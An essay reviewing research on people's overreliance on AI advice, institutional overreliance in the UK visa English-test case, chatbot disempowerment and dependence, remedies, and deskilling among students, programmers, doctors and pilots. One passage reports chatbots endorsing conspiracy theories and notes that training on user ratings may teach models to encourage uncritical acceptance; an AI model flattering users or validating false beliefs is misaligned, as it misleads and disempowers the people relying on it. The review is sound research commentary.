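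Sánchez also describes an experiment on complacency in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

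Experience seems to make people less likely to accept wrong answers from AI, though the size of the effect varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some with false AI alerts for an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false alerts. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way.

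AI can still help radiologists despite these risks. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez counts among the strongest evidence of benefit, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI than without it. The radiologists in the trial were presumably as prone to automation bias as anyone else, but the AI was right often enough that its help outweighed the errors they accepted.

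Dell'Acqua tested the model of effort on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and Dell'Acqua scored these judgments against the applicants' results in an international skills test. One group of recruiters had no AI, and the other three had AIs that were right about 75%, about 85% and 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and earned a bonus for accuracy. They got feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the other 32, which were the ones that counted.

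Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed the advice more often and made slightly worse decisions than recruiters with the weaker AI. The result about accuracy is less certain than the result about effort, though it has become a popular warning about good AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by how confident the recruiter felt. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) calculates from the experiment's tables that recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one.

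Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, but recruiters using it scored only about 74%. They overruled the AI too often and in the wrong places, so most of the loss came from underreliance, not the overreliance that "asleep at the wheel" suggests. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people try less hard when they have better AI, but it gives a hospital or an employer little reason to prefer a worse one.

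In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone, and adding AI tended to raise it when the person was better alone. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution that most of these experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers, and that results varied enormously between experiments.

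### Experiments with language models

Unlike a mammography tool, a language model can produce an argument for its answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people respond to such arguments, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

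People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people without AI (77% on average, against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

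The 79.8% figure covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, and they may well have been the ones who were stuck. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people consulted and followed it about 42% of the time. Many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer even without the chatbot. The fairest estimate of the harm is the drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%.

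Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's judgment as their own without examining it. They concede that surrender can be reasonable when the system is statistically better than the person. But in their experiment, people surrendered nearly as readily when the system was not better.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn from experience which assistant to trust, but only if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant, after which they could change their own answers. For some participants the assistant was right on each of the first four questions, and for others it was wrong on all four. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they then followed the assistant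 with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a bad record did not make the assistant less persuasive, and participants followed it 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the assistant with the good record.

In the same experiments, reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. People may therefore not need to see a long run of right answers before they trust a new system and stop checking it. Participants also followed AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65% in the last experiment).

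Jones and colleagues told their model, GPT-4.5, to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up. Ordinary chatbots rarely argue this forcefully for a mistaken answer, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use. Participants who noticed that the assistant was unreliable could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. This makes it harder for users to tell which of the origins discussed earlier explains a wrong answer.

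Doctors also seem prone to accepting wrong answers from AI. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them received advice from a language model, with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the rest. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased model output removed much of that benefit.

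People also still rely too little on AI. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, people overruled about 28% of its right answers and about 39% of its wrong ones. They were somewhat better than chance at telling the two apart, but because right answers were three times as common, they overruled more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

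The older pattern therefore holds for language models. People accept many wrong answers, often most of them, and also reject many right ones. These experiments can't be used to estimate an overreliance rate for the best models of late 2026, because they used older models and the researchers usually made a quarter or more of the answers wrong. People who see one error in a thousand answers may well catch a smaller share of the errors, since checking would seldom find one, but an experiment with five or seven questions is too short to show this.

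### The English-test case

Institutions can also accept a machine's output too readily. In February 2014 the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of organised cheating at London centres where foreign students took an English test for their visas. Stand-ins sat the speaking test for paying candidates. The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, asked ETS, the American organisation that owned the test, to find out how widespread the fraud was.

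ETS ran voice-recognition software over recordings from 2011 to 2014, looking for the same voice under different candidates' names. Its reviewers then listened to the matches. According to a 2019 investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, ETS classed 97% of 58,458 tests as suspicious. It declared 58% invalid, meaning reviewers had confirmed a match, and called the other 39% questionable.

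The Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results. It had no in-house expertise to validate the voice evidence, and the National Audit Office found that it did not get an expert opinion before it started. Some students were detained, and many could at first appeal only after leaving the country. By 2019 the courts had heard more than 12,000 appeals, and appellants had won about 3,600.

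Nobody yet knows how many of the accused were innocent. Some won appeals on other grounds, such as their right to family life, and some innocent people presumably left without appealing. An expert for the government later estimated that fewer than 1% of the confirmed matches were false, but another expert criticised the method. If 1% were false, more than 300 tests would have been wrongly invalidated.

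A result of 97% should have prompted a closer look, because the figure alone could not show whether nearly every candidate had cheated or the method was faulty. The human reviewers offered little protection against a faulty method, because they checked only what the software had checked, which was whether two voices matched. A match shows that one person's voice is in two files, but not that the files carry the right names. To establish the names, the investigation depended on records from test centres, some of which had run the fraud.

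The case is a good example of overreliance by an institution, whatever the software's true error rate was. The cheats acted deliberately, but nobody set out to punish honest students. An independent check of a few hundred cases, including interviews with the students, would have cost little compared with years of litigation.

### Advice and companionship

Unlike a visa decision, a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a partner may have no correct answer to be compared with. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use the person's own values as the standard instead. They call an interaction disempowering if it leads someone to believe false things about reality, to make value judgments that are not truly their own, or to act against their values. Losing a skill does not count in itself, since someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less in charge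 of their life.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They had an automated tool rate the conversations to protect users' privacy. The tool looked mainly for the *potential* for disempowerment, since a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what they did next. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send the chatbot's messages word for word.

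Actual harm is harder to find in such data, but some users acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed. Others sent messages it had drafted, regretted them, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These cases show that the harm occurs but not how often, and the rate of fewer than one in a thousand should not be quoted as a rate of harm.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. A model trained on such ratings may learn to encourage uncritical acceptance, even if no one at the company intends it. Among conversations with user feedback, this potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves feedback had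 changed.

The evidence on emotional dependence has a similar gap. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one on the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Users described compulsive use, relapse and attempts to quit. The posts help show what dependence feels like, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, since people join a forum about chatbot addiction because they already have a problem.

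A randomised trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, comes closer to showing causes. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, either by typing or by speaking with a chatbot that had a neutral or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

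Most attention went to the finding that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign usage time. They let participants choose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led to heavy use, or both. There was also no group that went without a chatbot. The trial provides good evidence about voice and topic, but only suggestive evidence that chatbots cause dependence.

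### Remedies and how they backfire

If people accept wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, a remedy should make checking easier or more rewarding. Shaw and Nave tested rewards in their third experiment, where half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. This raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, though they still accepted more than half of it. Because the participants got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which one mattered, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback alone helps considerably.

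**Explanations** should make answers easier to check, since the user can look for a flaw in the reasoning, but whether they do depends on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no clear improvement. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when the model gave a single answer with little or no explanation.

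The list format is a surprising source of error, because doctors draw up such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list looks as though someone has already considered the alternatives. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4 itself was right more often in that format (80% of cases, against 75% for the single answer). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

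Other research finds that explanations can do harm. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answer was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Sánchez offers a plausible reason. A radiologist can quickly check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes about as much thought as making the diagnosis. The reader is therefore tempted to judge the argument by how well it reads.

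Warnings are easy to add, which may be why they are so common. Jones and colleagues told their participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the first experiment, the adviser still talked them out of their original answer on the last question 79% of the time. The physicians' 20 hours of training was much stronger than a warning, but wrong advice misled them too. Neither experiment had an unwarned or untrained group for comparison, so warnings may help a little. But a general warning is weak because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather have models express doubt about particular answers. That could direct people's attention to the answers that need checking, but only if models are less confident when they are wrong, and the paper notes that language models have not done this reliably.

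**Forced pauses** make people wait, or commit to an answer of their own, before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these pauses reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants disliked the most effective versions most, and the pauses mainly helped people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Software companies have little reason to keep a feature that users dislike. The benefit may not come from the extra time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed 72.3% of the faulty advice, and people with unlimited time followed 74.6%.

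**Seeded errors** are wrong outputs that an organisation plants to see whether its staff catch them. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage. Seeding makes errors common enough to be worth looking for, and because the organisation knows the right answer, it can give staff the prompt feedback that everyday work seldom provides. Seeding also lets the organisation measure the overreliance rate directly.

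Planted errors could teach staff to distrust the system in general. In the hospital example, raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% would catch 100 more errors in every 10,000 cases. But if the planted errors also made staff overrule a little more than 1% of the system's correct outputs, the gain would disappear. A hospital that plants errors should therefore count wrongful rejections as carefully as missed errors. It also needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted error before it reaches a patient.

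A more radical remedy is to stop showing people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when an organisation collects the human and AI judgments independently and then combines them. The nurse can't defer to a score they haven't seen, and cases where the two disagree deserve a second look. But someone still has to assess every patient, which is the work the clinic bought the tool to avoid. To reduce that work, the clinic could have nurses assess perhaps one patient in twenty, chosen at random, without seeing the score, in line with Bainbridge's advice on regular practice.

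## What happens to skills that AI takes over

Suppose the clinic's nurses never practise triage without the AI tool. One morning the tool goes down, and three of them have to triage patients by hand. One did this for twenty years before the clinic bought the tool, but has become slow and misses warning signs, which is called deskilling. Another joined last year and never learned to triage, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call *never-skilling*. The third would still triage most patients correctly but no longer trusts their own judgment.

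The patients wait equally long in each case, but the remedies differ. The veteran needs a refresher course, the newcomer needs full training, and the hesitant nurse mainly needs to see how often their own judgments are right. Tsim and colleagues also warn of *mis-skilling*, in which a learner picks up something false that looks like real learning. For example, a trainee might learn from a flawed tool that young people don't have heart attacks.

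There is little evidence on whether people who rely on AI lose confidence in skills they still have. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. By the last survey, nearly all of them used AI daily, and they were less confident that they could prove that its answers to hard problems were correct. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, who were not always the same people, and there was no comparison group. Their doubts may also have been justified, since fewer than half solved the most complex problem. To show that people have kept a skill but lost the confidence to use it, researchers would have to find people who do well alone but abandon their own correct answers when an AI is available.

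### Why the test has to remove the AI

A student with a chatbot can hand in a perfect solution without having learned anything. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, therefore separates the work a person produces with AI from what the person can do alone. If K₀ is someone's unassisted ability before a period of AI use and K₁ their unassisted ability afterwards, the change in skill is K₁ − K₀. People also improve or get rusty for other reasons, so the effect of the AI is the difference between two changes:

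effect of AI = (K₁ − K₀ for people with AI) − (K₁ − K₀ for people without it)

Suppose two groups of students can each solve 40% of a set of problems. After a month, when tested without AI, those who practised without it can solve 70% and those who practised with it can solve 60%. The effect of AI is the difference between their gains, 20 − 30, or −10 percentage points. Now suppose a surgeon's success rate falls from 90% to 80% after a year of using AI, while colleagues without AI stay at 90%. The effect is again −10 points, but the surgeon has lost skill, whereas the students have only learned less than they could have. Most of the research concerns students and beginners, so it is mainly evidence about never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place.

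Scores achieved with AI can't replace this test. Fan describes 3.2 million recorded interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were improving.

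*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's speed at logic puzzles with AI help overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. That gap is weak evidence of harm, because people chose whether to ask and the weaker solvers may have asked more.

A test given right after a lesson can miss a difference that shows up weeks later, because effortful practice often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly.

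### Students

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups for mathematics practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and the third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of solutions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. They then attempted exam problems without AI.

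Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group during practice but 17% worse in the exam, enough to lower a score of 60 out of 100 to about 50. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better during practice, but their exam scores were not detectably different from the textbook group's.

Students using GPT Tutor more than doubled their performance in practice but showed no measurable extra learning, a more modest result than you would expect from how often people cite it as the solution. Fan also cautions that the trial is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the hints prevented the harm, since a small deficit could have gone undetected. The trial covered one school, one subject and a 2023 model.

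Several later trials had similar results. Fan reports that in experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved performance while people used it but lowered their later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person down to roughly the 34th percentile. The decline was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

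Other trials found no loss of skill. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some of their 211 students an AI assistant for a study session. These students then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the gain. An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found that beginners who learned programming with a code generator did just as well without it as beginners who had never used one. A week later they did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

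Fan suggests that the results depend on who does the thinking. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan's explanation is plausible, but no trial has randomly assigned how people think. Researchers can assign a tool, but students decide how to use it, and keener students may be more likely to ask for explanations.

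### Programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 professional programmers, most with about seven or more years' experience, to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution, and the other half had only the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

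The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because the group without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

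Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
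| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%, a difference that an overall average can hide. The groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the table can't show that asking for explanations protects learning.

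Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted. They were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn. In real jobs people may have more reason to understand the code, but they also have deadlines. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with tools that write whole programs unprompted, since some of the learning seemed to come from working out what to ask.

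*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger but less conclusive study, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite student competitions. The study inferred AI use from practice records, and users who were already losing interest may have turned to AI.

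### The colonoscopy study

The students and programmers in these trials were learning something new. The most discussed evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and it was on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

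The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience. This was the only direct evidence of deskilling in the research that Sánchez reviewed.

However, patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed in unrecorded ways. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients.

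The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may simply have found less because they were busier or more tired. Their total workload may have grown by less than the increase in colonoscopies, because they had previously spent some of their time on screening. The study had no records of how long doctors spent looking, which would help to settle this.

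Nineteen doctors is a small sample, and a few of them seem to account for most of the drop. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. It is hard to see why AI would weaken women's skills in particular. A simpler explanation is that some doctors had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which fits that explanation.

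The other outcomes did not clearly fall.

| Without AI | Before | After | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | No (p = 0.071) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | No |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | No |

Margondai and colleagues relay the objection that these results are hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The objection is weak for total adenomas, which fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result, though the study was too small to rule out chance. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which doctors found at the same rate as before. But they found only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

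Another result casts some doubt on the deskilling explanation. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. They may have become so much less attentive that AI only partly made up for it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be lower even if no doctor had lost any skill.

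A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients.

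The Norwegian result doesn't clearly refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The trials also tested different conditions, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something, rather than losing the ability to see it. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they could pick up a bad habit in that time.

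### Pilots

Aviation has had autopilots for much longer. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, even those who seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

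The study was small, and it didn't test the pilots before they began flying with automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Its findings on manual skill also conflict with other research. The Polish doctors cite a study in which heavy use of automation had diminished that skill, in a reply to their critics printed alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Still, if Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot could feel competent at the controls and be poorly prepared for an unfamiliar failure. This is a concern for AI because most of the skills it takes over are mental.

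### Calculators, satnavs and the case for optimism

The evidence has mostly gone against the prediction that new tools would ruin the mind, which dates back at least to Plato's complaint about writing. A meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025), cited by Margondai and colleagues, covered 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Benge and Scullin take this as evidence against "digital dementia" and for a "technological reserve", in which technology helps people stay mentally sharp.

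This is good evidence against a general decline, although the same association could appear if people whose minds are failing give up their computers. It is weaker evidence about particular skills, because someone in excellent cognitive health may still be unable to read a map. In another study that Margondai and colleagues cite, habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years.

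Calculators are a closer comparison because researchers tested what students could do. Meta-analyses of 79 classroom studies in 1986 and 54 in 2003 found that calculators generally improved students' computation and problem-solving. The 1986 analysis, by Hembree and Dessart, found an exception in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Nine-year-olds are still learning arithmetic, so a calculator can replace practice they need, while older students have already had that practice.

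Generative AI might affect skills differently from earlier tools because it can take over more of the task. A calculator multiplies two numbers but leaves the student to work out which numbers to multiply. A chatbot can do both and then write up the answer. Schools responded to earlier tools by teaching the harder thinking that machines couldn't do, but Fan notes that students now delegate this thinking most. In an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, 39.8% involved creating something and 30.2% involved analysis.

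For now this is a hypothesis. The conversations show what students asked for, but not whether they failed to learn something as a result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early studies of AI have not established any persistent decline after the assistance ends. The trials that found harm typically lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and no study has yet followed people who grew up with generative AI into working life. Calculators do show that the same tool can help one learner and hold back another, depending on what each has already mastered.

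### Which skills people can afford to lose

Losing a skill may not matter if the machine does the job better. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths need treatment. People have given up many skills this way, and the time it takes to preserve an obsolete one could go to something more useful.

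This is right about many skills, but not where people still need the skill to check the AI or to manage without it. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves call reallocation unsafe if institutions don't preserve the abilities needed when AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

The skills people need to check an AI's work depend on which errors matter. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because programmers can easily fix syntax mistakes with an AI query or a web search. They kept debugging, code reading and concepts, which programmers need in order to supervise AI-written code. The gap between the programmers with AI and the better-scoring group without it was largest on debugging.

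How much a skill matters during an AI outage depends on how long people can wait for the work. A company whose AI writes its advertisements can usually survive a week without new ones, but a clinic can't leave a waiting room unsorted for an hour. Most routine colonoscopies can wait a few days, so the stronger reason to keep doctors good at spotting polyps unaided is that an AI can miss some. Not everyone needs the skills kept for emergencies. A clinic may manage with two nurses on each shift who can triage by hand, but anyone who signs off an AI's work needs to be able to judge it.

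Some skills that AI can take over are still necessary for learning others. An experienced engineer could probably stop writing code by hand and remain a good debugger for some time, but a beginner who never writes any may not become one, because people learn to debug largely from their own mistakes. The same task can therefore be safe for an expert to hand over and unsafe for a novice. This creates a problem for employers because the simple work they are most tempted to automate is often the work juniors learn from.

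### Practising without AI

The obvious way to keep a skill is to use it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separately recording how well staff perform with and without it. Bainbridge proposed something similar for process plants.

The Norwegian trial makes it possible to estimate how many more patients would have a polyp missed if doctors practised without AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. Switching the AI off would therefore mean missing a polyp in about eight more patients out of every hundred. If a trainee does 200 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for one in ten, that comes to one or two patients a year. Trainees need the practice most, but experienced doctors could do it with little or no harm to patients,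 because they found no more polyps with AI than without it.

The harm to patients when trainees examine them without AI is uncertain. Most polyps never become cancer, and researchers don't yet know whether finding more of them with AI saves lives. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that AI also led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, many of them unnecessarily. But a patient who develops a cancer that the trainee could have prevented with AI gets no benefit from the trainee's education. Patients might reasonably ask to be told whether their examination will use AI.

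Organisations can avoid much of the harm and delay that practising without AI might cause. Trainees can practise on recordings of old cases, where nobody gets hurt and the right answer is already known. The forced pauses described earlier would also give triage nurses practice. They would take a few extra minutes, but the patient would still benefit from both the nurse's judgment and the AI's. In an office, practising without AI mainly slows the work. Four of the 26 programmers who worked without AI in Shen and Tamkin's study did not finish, and a customer would have had to wait for that work.

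It is less clear that practice is enough. In the second half of the Polish study, the doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than any practice schedule would require. If their skills declined despite that much unassisted work, there is reason to doubt that an occasional day without AI would fix the problem. If the doctors had instead fallen into a habit of waiting for the AI, they may have needed feedback on what they were missing more than they needed extra practice. No trial has yet compared doctors who have scheduled practice with doctors who don't.

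### Tutors that withhold answers

Learners can also keep using the AI but have it do less of the work. It can give hints, as GPT Tutor does, or critique the learner's own work. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect.

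Withholding too much help can backfire. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, Alsaiari and colleagues compared feedback that told students what to change with questions that only prompted them to reflect. Students given direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflective questions. Feedback that combined both led to the most revision, so a good tutor probably has to give some answers.

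The harder problem is getting people to use such a tutor when they can easily open an ordinary chatbot. Before their main trial, Shen and Tamkin ran pilot studies in which they told some paid participants not to use AI. In one pilot, 35% of them used it anyway. In the next, which had stricter warnings, about 25% did. A school can keep chatbots out of a supervised exam, but it has much less control over homework.

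*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) proposes that assistants give feedback that exercises the user's memory and critical thinking, and sometimes encourage people to stop using them. It finds no apparent economic incentive for developers to do either, so it calls for public information campaigns and regulation. Schools and employers have a stronger incentive to protect these skills, since it hurts them later if their students and staff can't do the work. They could choose AI tutors by how well learners perform after the tutor is switched off.

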